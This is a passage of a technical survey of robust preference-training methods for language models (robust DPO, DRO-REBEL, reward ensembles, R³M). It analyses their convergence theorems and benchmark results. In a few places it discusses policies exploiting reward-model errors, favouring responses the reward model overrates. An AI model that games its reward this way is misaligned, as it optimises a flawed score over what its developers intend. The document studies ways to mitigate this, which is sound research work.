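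| Method | Unified-Feedback | HHH Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 76.5 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Robust reward model, ρ = 0.1 | 76.9 | 83.3 | 73.6 |
| Ordinary reward model and PPO | 59.8 | 66.9 | 59.9 |
| Robust reward model and PPO, ρ = 0.1 | 59.8 | 68.1 | 61.6 |
| Ordinary DPO | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| Robust DPO, ρ = 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |

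Robust DPO gains the most, but it also gains on Unified-Feedback, where there is no shift, so something besides protection against shift must contribute. Accuracy on Unified-Feedback is highest, at 64.5%, when ρ = 1 and all the weight goes to the hardest pair in each batch. Ordinary DPO may not have finished learning after its single pass through the data, and focusing on hard pairs may have sped up learning.

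The differences between robust and ordinary reward models are close to the variation between runs. Mandal and colleagues removed a source related to HHH Alignment from the training data, which makes the benchmark a more genuine test of distribution shift. The best robust models then scored 80.6% on HHH Alignment, and the ordinary one 78.2%. But a second ordinary model trained on the same reduced data scored 79.6%, and the two ordinary models differed by 2.2 points on MT-Bench.

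The largest reported gain comes from RewardBench, a set of pairs for testing reward models. In a single run with a radius of ρ = 0.4, the robust reward model's accuracy on the mathematics pairs was 71.1%, compared with 47.7% for the ordinary model. But over five runs at the same radius, average accuracy on all reasoning pairs fell from the ordinary model's 66.8% to 52.1%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. At a radius of 0.2, average reasoning accuracy rose to 71.4%, while accuracy on difficult chat pairs fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. For Mistral, no robust reward model had a higher RewardBench average than the ordinary one.

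Robust PPO at ρ = 0.1 raised the reasoning score from 45.9% to 55.9% in one run. All of the gain came from mathematics, and accuracy on the six programming subsets fell by about four points on average. The policies' RewardBench scores are not comparable with those of the reward models. A policy gets a pair right if it gives the preferred text a higher probability, without dividing by the reference policy's probability, so response length can affect the result.

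These experiments can't show which step should be robust. Robust PPO always used a reward model trained with the same radius, so neither step was tested alone. PPO also trained on only 5,000 examples, while DPO used 400,000. And for Mistral, ordinary PPO ranked just 36.8% of the Unified-Feedback pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, so an improvement over it is weak evidence for robust PPO.

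On eight H100 processors, training the Gemma reward model took about 6 hours, DPO took 5 hours, and PPO took 10 minutes. At the same speed, PPO on all 400,000 examples would take about 13 hours, plus the time to train the reward model.

### DRO-REBEL and fresh responses

In robust DPO, the ambiguity ball stays centered on pairs collected before training, even after the policy generates quite different responses. Sahu and Wells instead center the ball on new responses from the current model. Their method, DRO-REBEL, adds distributional robustness to REBEL, an algorithm that replaces policy optimization with a series of regressions.

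For two responses to the same prompt, let Δr be the difference between their rewards. Let hₜ be the log-ratio gap between them, measured from the model at the start of round t instead of from the original reference policy. REBEL's loss for the pair is

(hₜ/η − Δr)²,

where η sets the size of the update. If η = 0.1 and one response has a reward 2 higher than the other, training aims for a gap of 0.2, which multiplies the odds of the better response by about 1.2. DPO learns only which response won, whereas this regression also uses how much better it was.

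A round of DRO-REBEL goes as follows:

1. Draw prompts and generate two responses to each with the current model.
2. Score the responses and compute each Δr.
3. Freeze a copy of the current model, from which to measure hₜ.
4. Compute the regression losses and make them robust, with KL or chi-squared weights or with a Wasserstein gradient penalty, much as in the DPO versions.
5. Take one or more gradient steps, then start the next round with new responses.

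DPO can train on a dataset of labelled pairs, but DRO-REBEL has to generate responses throughout training and needs a numerical reward for any response the model might write. The reward can come from a learned reward model or from a fixed formula, such as overlap with a reference answer. Sahu and Wells allow for errors in the reward differences but assume that these errors average to zero. A reward model that consistently overrates long responses violates this assumption, and generating more responses doesn't correct this bias.

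The weights also favour different pairs than they do in KLDPO. An ordinary KLDPO run starts with equal weights. Here, hₜ is zero at the start of each round, so the loss is (Δr)² and the largest weights go to the pairs with the largest reward differences. For differences of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, KL weights at τ = 1 are about 2%, 2% and 96%. If the third difference is large because the reward model made a mistake, the robust method trains mostly on that incorrect difference.

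REBEL also doesn't anchor the policy to a fixed reference policy. It limits how far the policy moves in each round, but these moves accumulate. If every regression were exact and the reward stayed fixed, the policy after T rounds would equal the KL-regularized optimum with β = 1/(ηT). Sahu and Wells's emotion experiment used η = 0.01 and 40 rounds, which gives β = 2.5. Another 960 rounds would lower β to 0.1, so the number of rounds also controls the strength of regularization.

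Sahu and Wells found that the robust REBEL variants did better than the robust DPO variants, but the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of fresh responses. In the emotion experiment, the DPO methods also received 64 new pairs in every round. However, REBEL was trained on the reward difference for each pair, while DPO was trained on a random label drawn from the Bradley-Terry model. The rewards lay between 0 and 1, so even the largest possible difference gave the better response only a 73% chance of being preferred. REBEL may have done better largely because its training signal was much less noisy.

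### Using the lowest plausible reward

Robust training over a ball around the training data still produces a single reward model, and the policy step then optimizes against it as if it were correct. An ensemble instead uses several reward models, whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Taking the minimum prevents the policy from exploiting an overestimate if at least one model doesn't overestimate the reward. It helps little when all the models share the same error, which is likely if they were trained on the same data.

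Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a KL-robust reward,

−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)],

where the expectation runs over the ensemble. This is the penalized worst case from KLDPO, applied to the possible rewards of one response instead of to the losses of many pairs. A large τ gives the mean and a small τ the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ.

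Suppose four members score a response at 2 and the fifth scores it at −1. The mean is 1.4, and the robust reward is 0.43 at τ = 1 and −0.84 at τ = 0.1. The variance formula gives a similar 0.5 at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 it gives −7.6, far below the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues note that this can happen, yet recommend the variance formula as a default for small ensembles because it is hard to infer the rest of the distribution from a few scores. They also set τ equal to β for simplicity, so at the common value β = 0.1, one low score can push the formula's result below every member's score.

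Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that a pure worst case is too conservative and depends too much on how well the ensemble represents the real uncertainty. They maximize

w · (objective under the nominal reward) + (1 − w) · (objective under the worst reward).

Their reward model has five output heads on a shared base. Each head predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the nominal reward. They trained Llama-3-8B with PPO on 24 processors and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and related skills. After 200 steps, average accuracy was 1.0 points higher than with the nominal reward alone for w = 0.4, and 1.4 points higher for w = 0.6. After 800 steps, the gains were 2.4 and 2.0 points. This growth fits the idea that errors in the reward do more damage as training continues. The benchmarks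 did not test performance under a shift in users' preferences.

Part of the protection comes from weakening the reward signal. Yan and colleagues replaced the rewards with random numbers and found that using the lowest of the five heads' scores damaged the model less than using random scores directly. Setting all rewards to zero did the least damage. The minimum of five independent standard normal scores has a standard deviation about a third smaller than that of a single score, so the policy is trained on less noise. Taking the minimum can also make a useful reward less informative.

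### Treating wrong labels as outliers

Reward modelling can also be made robust to mistakes in the data by discarding high-loss pairs, whereas distributionally robust optimization gives them more weight. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) fits the reward model only to the fraction 1 − ε of pairs with the lowest loss, much as DORO trims each batch.

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every pair but let a few labels be outliers. Their method, R³M, adds an adjustable term δ to each reward difference and charges for using it. The DPO version of the loss is

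−log σ(m + δ) + c · |δ|,

with c between 0 and 1. For a given margin the best δ is max(log((1 − c)/c) − m, 0), so most pairs have δ = 0 when c is large enough. Substituting this value back shows what the method does to training: a pair's gradient weight becomes the smaller of σ(−m) and c.

In the batch of four pairs, with c = 0.6, only the pair at margin −1.5 has a positive δ. Its weight falls from 0.82 to 0.60, and its share of the total weight falls from 45% to 38%. It keeps far more influence than under Dr. DPO or trimming, which is useful if it is the batch's only dangerous request, correctly labelled with a refusal, but does more harm if its label is wrong.

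Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with R³M and with DPO, and had Claude 3 Sonnet compare each trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, R³M won 64.1% of comparisons and DPO 59.9%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 62.1% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. R³M flagged 1.2% of the dialogue pairs and 10.8% of the summary pairs, and Claude agreed less often with the labels of flagged pairs.

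By the paper's theorem, the reward estimate converges as fast as on clean data if sufficiently few labels are wrong. But the theorem's choice of penalty corresponds to c = 1, at which every δ is zero and R³M becomes ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem therefore doesn't establish an advantage for the outlier terms, and the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

### Choosing a route

| Route | What it covers | New responses in training | Main added cost over DPO | Main way of failing | What can be inspected or reused |
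|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust reward model, then an ordinary policy step | New weights on recorded pairs | Yes | Reward model and reinforcement learning | The policy finds responses that the model overrates | The reward model |
| Robust policy step | New mix of existing prompts | Yes | Reward model and reinforcement learning | Scores are not comparable across prompts | The reward model and the prompt weights |
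| Robust DPO | New weights on recorded pairs | No | Very little for KL or total variation | The responses become outdated | The policy's implicit reward |
| DRO-REBEL | Shifts around newly generated pairs | Every round | Reward signal and generation | Large reward errors get large weights | The reward signal, which need not be robust |
| Pessimistic ensemble | Reward errors on which members disagree | Yes | Several reward heads or models | Members share an error, or the policy learns too little | The ensemble |
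| Outlier terms (R³M) | A small share of wrong labels | Optional | Very little | Rare but correct pairs lose influence | The list of flagged pairs |

The main argument for a separate reward model is that a developer can check it before training a policy. They can compare its rankings with judgements from the intended audience and correct it. They can then use the same model to train several policies or to choose among their responses. A reward model also allows training on prompts that have no preference labels. If users start asking about medication, the developer can train the policy on medication questions even though all the labelled pairs concern cooking. This helps only if the reward model scores answers about medication accurately, which training it with a robust loss on cooking pairs doesn't guarantee.

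The first argument for DPO is that policy optimization can exploit errors in a reward model. As the earlier example of overoptimization showed, the KL penalty can be too weak to keep a policy away from a rare response that the reward model overrates. A robust reward loss limits errors on recorded pairs, but policy optimization can exploit errors on any response the policy can generate. DPO avoids this problem because it never queries a reward model, though it can still make unseen responses more likely without any feedback on whether they are good.

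Robust DPO suits a developer who has little computing power to spare and a fixed dataset whose responses resemble those the finished model will write. A robust reward model is more useful when several policies will share it, or when unlabelled prompts from the new setting are available. The robust policy step also requires that rewards mean the same thing on every prompt.

DRO-REBEL is attractive when the policy's responses change a lot during training and the reward remains reliable on the new ones. A program that checks whether code passes its tests is more likely to remain reliable than a model trained to predict people's preferences. If the main concern is that the reward is unreliable, an ensemble of reward models addresses it more directly, provided that its members make different mistakes.

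A developer can also combine the routes by using a robust reward model to label fresh responses for DPO. This keeps the simple DPO loss and leaves a reward model that people can test, but the policy will still learn any error the reward model makes consistently. Having people relabel a sample of each batch would help catch such errors before the next round.

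## What the convergence theorems guarantee

Theorems about robust DPO give three kinds of guarantee. A deployment guarantee limits the loss after a distribution shift. An optimization guarantee ensures that training reaches the minimum of the robust loss. An estimation guarantee ensures that, as the data grow, the fitted parameters approach those that unlimited data would give. Below, R(θ) is the largest average loss over the ball around the population distribution, and R_n(θ) is the same quantity for the ball around the empirical distribution of n training pairs.

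### Loss after deployment

The deployment guarantee follows from the definition of R(θ). If the deployment distribution lies in the ball, the model's average loss on it cannot exceed R(θ), however the model was trained. The reference policy's loss is always 0.69, so a policy that minimizes R over a class that includes the reference has an average loss of at most 0.69 on every distribution in the ball.

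R depends on the unknown population, but held-out pairs can give an upper estimate. For a KL ball, the dual implies that R(θ) ≤ τρ + τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)] for every τ. If the developer fixes τ before looking at the held-out pairs, an ordinary average estimates the expectation, and standard confidence limits apply if the loss has a known maximum. The same τ gives a bound for every radius. If the batch of four pairs were the whole population, τ = 0.5 would give a bound of 1.12 + 0.5ρ. At radius 0.14 this is 1.19, compared with an exact worst case of 1.08. At radius 0.83, which covers a group's growth from 5% to 50% of the population, it is 1.54. Both bounds are above 0.69, the reference policy's loss, so neither guarantees an improvement over that policy.

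No theorem can establish that the deployment distribution is in the ball. That depends on the developer's estimate of the shift.

### Reaching the minimum

The optimization and estimation theorems assume the log-linear policy from the Wasserstein calculations, whose log-ratio gap h is linear in the parameters θ. The features usually have length at most 1, and θ has length at most B. Because h is linear in θ, the DPO loss is convex in θ. The robust loss is a maximum of convex functions, so it is also convex, and any local minimum is a global minimum.

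Mandal and colleagues state a guarantee for DPO that is robust in total variation. About 1/ε² gradient steps, each on a batch of about 1/ε² pairs, bring the expected robust loss to within order ε of its minimum. The total is roughly 1/ε⁴ pairs, so making ε ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data. The batches must be large because small ones underestimate the worst case. With β = 0.1, B = 1, ρ = 0.1 and a reference policy from the same class, their formula gives a batch size of about 49,000 pairs to bring this bias below 0.05.

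The proof that the bias shrinks as √(log n / n) contains an error. It uses the average of the worst-case weights as an upper bound on their root mean square, but the root mean square is always at least as large as the average. A rare pair with a high loss can make the bias exceed the claimed bound. Suppose one pair in a million has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. At ρ = 0.1, the true robust loss is 0.10, because the adversary can move a tenth of the probability onto the rare pair. But about 90% of batches of 100,000 do not contain that pair, so the average robust loss over batches is 0.01. The bias is therefore 0.09, twice the 0.045 that the bound allows.

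The theorem for the robust policy step in RLHF has a more basic problem, because it assumes that every example in a batch keeps at least some minimum positive weight. This assumption fails for a total-variation ball of radius ρ once ρ reaches 1/n, where n is the batch size, because the worst case then removes all the weight from at least one example.

Label-only robustness is easier to optimize because small batches cause no bias. Wu and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/ε² examples in total are enough for their robust ranking loss, which includes the pairwise case. They note that their ambiguity set differs from that of Mandal and colleagues, so the two rates apply to different problems. In online training, the objective is no longer convex, and their theorem guarantees only a point where a smoothed version of the loss is nearly flat.

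### Approaching the ideal parameter

Let θ_ρ be the parameter that minimizes R and θ_n the one that minimizes R_n. Xu and colleagues bound the distance between them under a coverage assumption. Let u be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair. The assumption is that some λ > 0 satisfies

E_P[(v · u)²] ≥ λ for every direction v of length 1 and every distribution P in the ball.

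The pairs must therefore contain information about every direction in feature space under every distribution in the ball. The largest λ that satisfies this condition is the coverage constant, which is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of u across all distributions in the ball.

For WDPO, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ_n − θ_ρ‖² ≤ √(8 · ℓ_max² · log(2/δ) / (γ²λ²n)),

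where ℓ_max = log(1 + e^(4βB)) is the largest possible loss and γ = β² · σ(4βB) · σ(−4βB) is the smallest curvature of the loss. The squared distance falls as n^(−1/2), so the distance itself falls as n^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many pairs. For plain DPO the distance falls as n^(−1/2), and halving it takes four times as many.

The radius affects the formula only through λ, but it also changes the target, θ_ρ. More data bring the model closer to θ_ρ, which in general is not the best parameter for either the training population or the users after a shift.

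The proof goes as follows:

1. The dual of the Wasserstein problem turns the worst-case loss into a minimum, over the price κ of moving a pair, of κρ^p plus an ordinary average. The gap between R and R_n is therefore at most the largest gap, over all κ, between a population average and a sample average.
2. Each number in that average lies between 0 and ℓ_max. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers can stray from its expectation, then gives |R(θ) − R_n(θ)| ≤ ℓ_max · √(log(2/δ) / (2n)).
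3. Since θ_n minimizes R_n, applying this bound at θ_n and at θ_ρ shows that R(θ_n) exceeds R(θ_ρ) by at most twice as much.
4. The second derivative of a pair's loss in direction v is β²σ(m)σ(−m) · (v · u)². Its average is at least γλ under every distribution in the ball, so the maximum R also curves upwards at least that strongly. This property, called strong convexity, gives R(θ_n) − R(θ_ρ) ≥ (γλ/2) · ‖θ_n − θ_ρ‖².

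The slow rate comes from combining the last two steps. The error in the loss shrinks as n^(−1/2), but near its minimum the loss grows with the square of the distance from the minimum, so the error in the parameter shrinks only as n^(−1/4). The proof for plain DPO uses the gradient instead. At the ideal parameter, the average gradient is zero in the population and of order n^(−1/2) in the sample. Because the gradient grows in proportion to the distance from that parameter, the parameter error also shrinks as n^(−1/2). Xu and colleagues could not use this argument for the robust loss, because its worst-case distribution changes with the parameter. They leave a better rate as an open question.

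### What the constants mean in practice

This example uses β = 0.1, B = 1, ten features and 95% confidence. Feature differences have length at most 2, so the ten eigenvalues of their covariance matrix add up to at most 4, and the smallest is at most 0.4. With λ = 0.4, ℓ_max = 0.913 and γ = 0.0024, the bound on the squared distance is 5,161/√n. Any two parameters of length at most 1 are at most 2 apart, so the squared distance is already at most 4. The theorem improves on that limit only when n exceeds (5,161/4)², or about 1.7 million pairs, and UltraFeedback has about 60,000.

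The model in this example is also very limited, since its margins cannot exceed 0.4. The next table covers larger parameters. Its last two columns show how many pairs it takes to guarantee that every margin is within 0.1 of its ideal value.

| B | Largest margin | WDPO, to beat the size of the parameter set | WDPO, margins within 0.1 | Plain DPO, margins within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 million | 430 million | 3.6 million |
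| 5 | 2 | 76,000 | 12 billion | 19 million |
| 10 | 4 | 600,000 | 1.5 trillion | 670 million |

The third column falls at first because a larger parameter set is easier to beat. All the entries depend on β and B only through their product, so the first row also holds for β = 0.01 and B = 10. (The DPO bound of Xu and colleagues contains a free regularization constant, which they also call λ. The last column lets it go to zero and assumes that the training sample has a coverage constant of 0.4.)

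Even λ = 0.4 is too optimistic for this setting. Because both responses come independently from the same policy, the average squared length of u is at most 2. The coverage constant λ is then at most 0.2, which raises the threshold from 1.7 million pairs to at least 6.7 million. The upper limit on λ is inversely proportional to the number of features, so the number of pairs needed grows with the square of the number of features.

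The proof is looser than it has to be. With B = 1, the losses all lie between 0.51 and 0.91, and using the width of this range in place of ℓ_max lowers the threshold from 1.7 million to about 320,000. Both thresholds measure how much data is required for the theorem's guarantee to apply, and training may well need less.

### The exponential constant for KL

For KLDPO, the theorem replaces ℓ_max² by

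τ_max² · exp(ℓ_max/τ_min),

where τ_min and τ_max limit the best temperature in the dual. The rate is again n^(−1/4). The exponential appears because the dual averages exp(ℓ/τ), and a few pairs with high losses can dominate this average when τ is small. Xu and colleagues point to similar constants elsewhere in the theory of KL-robust learning.

The exponent in their formula should be twice as large, because Hoeffding's inequality uses the square of the range. Subtracting the smallest loss from all the others before taking exponentials can offset part of this increase without changing the worst-case weights. The table shows how many pairs are needed to make the bound smaller than the size of the parameter set in the example with B = 1 and τ_min = τ_max = τ.

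| τ | Formula as published | Exponent corrected | Corrected, smallest loss subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1 million | 19 million | 2.5 million |
| 0.1 | 180 million | 1.7 trillion | 60 million |
| 0.005 | 10^81 | 10^160 | 10^71 |

At the temperatures of the larger Llama runs, 0.005 and 0.01, the theorem promises nothing for any dataset that could exist.

The theorem also requires τ_min to be positive. For a ball of fixed radius, this cannot hold for every parameter value, because all losses are equal at the reference policy and the optimal temperature there is therefore zero. Fixing the temperature, as KLDPO does in practice, avoids the problem.

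### A parameter chosen from the data

Sahu and Wells found a gap in the third step of the proof. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a parameter chosen before seeing the data, but θ_n is chosen to minimize the loss on those data. The sample is therefore likely to underestimate its loss.

Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on 100 pairs. A model picked in advance has about a 0.2% chance of getting 65 or more right. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is about 83%, so the usual confidence limit is wrong for the model with the best score. The parameter κ and the temperature τ have the same problem, because their best values also depend on the data.

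To fix this, Sahu and Wells prove that the bound holds for all parameters at once. They cover the parameter set with a fine, finite net and apply Hoeffding's inequality to each point, with a correspondingly smaller chance of error. Any other parameter is close to a point of the net, and the loss changes little over that distance. The net also covers the dual variable. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of features d, but only its logarithm enters the bound. The squared distance is then of order √(d log n / n), so the rate remains n^(−1/4) apart from the logarithm.

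For WDPO in the worked example, a net with spacing 0.0001 needs at most 20,001^10 points. This raises log(2/δ) from 3.7 to about 103 and the threshold from 1.7 million to nearly 50 million pairs, before covering κ.

Sahu and Wells also object that the original bounds appear not to depend on d. The dependence is hidden in λ, which usually shrinks as features are added.

The bound on the loss is more useful than the bound on the parameters. The first three steps need no coverage assumption, and together with the net they show that the fitted model's worst-case loss is close to the minimum. In the example, 60,000 pairs are enough to bring the loss within about 0.05 of the minimum, but far too few for the parameter bound to be informative. The loss also matters more than the distance between two parameter vectors to someone who wants a model that performs well after a shift.

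Jian and Yang control the error for all parameters at once, so their theorem does not have this gap. Their bound shrinks as n_min^(−1/4), where n_min is the number of pairs in the smallest group. The smallest group matters because the adversary may shift weight to it. If it supplies 300 of 10,000 pairs, the factor n^(−1/4) is 2.4 times as large as for the whole dataset. Part of the bound contains an unspecified constant. With six groups, a label radius of 0.05 and otherwise the same values as above, the rest of the bound is smaller than the size of the parameter set only if the smallest group has at least 2.6 million pairs. The theorem assumes coverage at the perturbed prompts and a fixed penalty for changing prompts.

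### A faster rate for squared error

For DRO-REBEL, which fits reward differences with a squared error, Sahu and Wells prove that the squared distance is of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. This restores the n^(−1/2) rate for the distance itself. Their proof, like the one for plain DPO, is based on comparing gradients rather than losses. Squared error also helps with the constants because its curvature is the same everywhere. The curvature of the DPO loss shrinks exponentially as margins grow, which is why γ is so small in the bottom row of the table for WDPO.

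The faster rate requires coverage in every round of training, along with further conditions that depend on the type of ball. For a Wasserstein ball, there must be a mathematically regular way to choose the adversary's replacement for each pair, and the gradient must vary smoothly enough with κ. For a KL ball, the best temperature must stay within fixed positive limits, and the observed rewards must contain some noise, which ensures that the losses vary and so the data determine the best temperature. For chi-squared balls, the faster rate is only a conjecture.

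Sahu and Wells are inconsistent about whether the result extends to DPO. In their list of contributions, they state that the same methods yield the faster rate for WDPO and KLDPO. Later, they say only that the analysis should carry over if strong convexity and the covering conditions can be verified for the DPO loss, and they also call the optimal rate for robust DPO an open problem. They give no theorem for DPO, so the more cautious statement is more reliable. The KL proof would certainly need changes, because its noise condition requires the losses to vary at every parameter, but at the reference policy every DPO loss equals log 2 (about 0.69).

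When the temperature τ is fixed, KLDPO minimizes τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)], which has the same minimizer as E[exp(ℓ/τ)]. The latter is an ordinary average of a convex loss, so the argument for plain DPO applies and gives the n^(−1/2) rate. This argument needs coverage only in the training population, not under every distribution in the ball. The constant is still exponential in 1/τ, and the argument assumes that training computes weights over the whole dataset rather than separately for each small batch.

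### How a large ball loses coverage

Suppose the training prompts are split equally among ten subjects, each with its own feature. If users stop asking about one subject, the remaining pairs contain no information about its feature, and the smallest eigenvalue drops to zero. This shift has a KL divergence of log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105, so coverage fails in any KL ball of at least that radius. Coverage is also weaker in smaller balls. If λ is 0.2 in the training population, it falls to 0.12 at a radius of 0.01 and to 0.04 at 0.05. The number of pairs needed grows as 1/λ², so the ball of radius 0.05 requires about 23 times as many. The radius of 0.83 for the growing group is far too large for the theorem to apply.

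For a Wasserstein ball with p = 2 and distances measured in feature space, there is an exact formula. If λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue in the training population, the adversary can reduce it to

(√λ₀ − ρ)²,

which reaches zero at ρ = √λ₀. Since λ₀ is at most 4/d, coverage always fails once the radius reaches 2/√d. With ten features this limit is 0.63, and with 1,000 it is 0.06.

The estimation theorems are therefore weakest for models with many features that face large shifts, which are the models that most need robustness. Coverage is only a sufficient condition, however, so robust training can still work without it. In the ten-subject example, a shift that removes one subject makes the shifted data uninformative about that subject, but the training data still include it. The bound on the worst-case loss also still holds, because its proof does not use coverage.

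### What no theorem covers

Xu and colleagues remark that their analysis extends to sufficiently smooth neural networks, but the proof as written does not cover them. The second derivative of the DPO loss contains a term proportional to the second derivative of the log-ratio gap h. This term is zero for a log-linear policy, but for a neural network it can be negative and large enough to cancel the curvature that the fourth step relies on. For nonlinear reward models, Mandal and colleagues more cautiously expect convergence to a point where the robust loss is flat, and to the global minimum only under further assumptions.

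The objectives in the theorems also differ from those that developers train. The estimation theorems do not bound the error from WDPO's squared gradient penalty, KLDPO's batch-level weights, or the few ascent steps that Jian and Yang take in place of an exact maximum. They do not cover the effect of stopping training early either.

Every guarantee here is about average loss on pairs of responses. A pair that the model ranks incorrectly has a loss of at least 0.69, so a model with an average loss of 0.5 could still rank up to 72% of pairs incorrectly. The theorems also don't limit how often the model writes something harmful, since it can write responses that appear in no pair.

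## Testing under a simulated preference shift

The theorems do not cover real language models, so the practical case for robust DPO depends on experiments. Real changes in preferences are slow and expensive to observe, so researchers usually simulate a shift by training a model on labels from one reward function and testing it with another.

### Anger and fear

The standard test mixes two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

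r_α = α · r₁ + (1 − α) · r₂.

The training labels come from the mixture with weight α₀. After training, the model responds to new prompts, and mixtures with other weights α are used to score the responses. The shift grows as α moves further from α₀.

Xu and colleagues used anger as r₁ and fear as r₂. They trained a classifier to detect emotions in short social media posts and used its scores, from 0 to 1, as rewards. GPT-2 completed the opening words of each post in two ways, and a Bradley-Terry model labelled the pair at α₀ = 0.1, so the labels mostly favoured fear. DPO did best when α was close to 0.1, and its score fell as the weight moved towards anger. KLDPO and WDPO had steadier scores and beat DPO under the shift. The results appear only as curves, without error bars. The same pattern held for a geometric mixture, r₁^α · r₂^(1 − α).

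Each curve for the first mixture is a straight line, apart from sampling noise, so its two ends determine the rest. This is because the mixture score is αA + (1 − α)F, where A and F are the average anger and fear scores of a model's responses. A model looks robust in this test if A is not much lower than F.

A model can beat DPO under a large preference shift by learning very little. Suppose the reference policy scores 0.45 on both emotions, and DPO raises fear to 0.75 while lowering anger to 0.25. The untrained reference policy's line is flat, and it beats DPO at every α above 0.6. A DPO run stopped halfway, with scores of 0.60 on fear and 0.35 on anger, also beats the full run in that range.

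Every label in the experiment is uncertain, and on contested pairs KLDPO acts like DPO with a larger β. The natural controls would be DPO with a larger β and the reference policy, but the plots include neither.

Sahu and Wells repeated the experiment. The scores of DPO and REBEL again fell linearly. WDPO and KLDPO improved modestly on DPO, and the robust versions of REBEL did better still, with the chi-squared version the most stable. Each score is an average over 64 prompts. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the average has a standard error of 0.05, so small gaps between curves could be due to chance.

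The paper's descriptions of the classifier also conflict. The main text describes a classifier that scores each emotion independently, but the appendix describes one that picks a single emotion per text. If the appendix is correct, the scores for anger and fear add up to at most 1, so no model could average above 0.5 on both.

### Scoring other objectives

Xu and colleagues ran a larger test with ArmoRM, a public reward model that gives separate scores for 19 objectives, such as honesty and verbosity. They had Llama-3.2-1B write two responses to each prompt in HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, and used an equal mixture of two ArmoRM objectives to label which response was preferred. They then scored the trained models on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five measures for each of three pairs of training objectives.

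They describe three of the five objectives as unseen in training, which is true only for the models trained on correctness and helpfulness. The most informative result is that, for those models, the robust methods beat DPO on correctness and helpfulness too. Protection against a shift cannot explain a gain on the training objectives, so either the DPO run was poorly tuned or the robust losses help with something other than shift. KLDPO's reweighting is an unlikely explanation, given the high temperatures in this experiment.

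For a similar reason, scores on the unseen objectives are weak evidence. They all come from one network, and a more correct response will usually be more helpful. A new audience's preferences could differ from the old one's much more than these objectives differ from each other.

Sahu and Wells report the same ordering of methods in their version of this test, again only in charts. They give α₀ as 0.1 instead of 0.5, so their test is not an exact replication.

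### How much of the gain comes from a weak baseline?

KLDPO's largest improvements are on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six capability benchmarks. Xu and colleagues generated ten responses to each HelpSteer2 prompt and trained on the two with the highest and lowest ArmoRM scores. With Llama-3.1-8B, KLDPO scored 0.75 on IFEval and 0.24 on the hard problems in the MATH benchmark, compared with 0.62 and 0.03 for plain DPO.

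A score of 3% on MATH is suspiciously low for this model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists Llama 3.1-8B at 23% on the hardest level of MATH. Accenture's catalogue page *llama 3.1 8b instruct* gives the model an IFEval score of 80.4 before any further training. Test settings differ, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that DPO badly damaged the model, while KLDPO left its MATH score about the same and its IFEval score somewhat lower.

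Jian and Yang trained the same three Llama models on UltraFeedback prompts, also using ArmoRM to choose the best and worst responses. The table compares the resulting scores, in percent, with those from the HelpSteer2 experiments. Each robust score is the best among the published settings.

| Model and benchmark | HelpSteer2, DPO | HelpSteer2, KLDPO | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, three-level method |
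|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, IFEval | 48 | 56 | 51.3 | 53.1 |
| 1B, MATH | 8 | 8 | 8.1 | 9.4 |
| 3B, IFEval | 55 | 74 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| 3B, MATH | 8 | 19 | 21.4 | 21.1 |
| 8B, IFEval | 62 | 75 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| 8B, MATH | 3 | 24 | 19.5 | 20.9 |

For the 8B model, KLDPO gains 13 points on IFEval and 21 on MATH over its own baseline. It scores no higher than the UltraFeedback baseline on IFEval and 4.5 points higher on MATH. By this crude measure, the weak baseline accounts for the whole IFEval gain and about four fifths of the MATH gain.

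The results for the smaller models fit this explanation less well. With the 3B model, KLDPO's IFEval score is 12 points above even the UltraFeedback baseline. With the 1B model, the two baselines score nearly the same, and KLDPO still gains 8 points on IFEval, though none on MATH. Some of KLDPO's advantage on IFEval may therefore be real.

The two pipelines differ in several ways that could affect the baseline. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.01 and trained for two epochs, while Jian and Yang used β = 0.1 and one epoch. At the smaller β, the policy has to move ten times as far from the reference to reach the same margin. The learning rates differ in the opposite direction, with the HelpSteer2 runs using one ten times smaller. More training hurt the 8B DPO model, whose IFEval score fell from 0.62 after two epochs to 0.53 after four. Xu and colleagues chose two epochs based on the 1B model's results,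 and they report no shorter 8B run and no run with a larger β.

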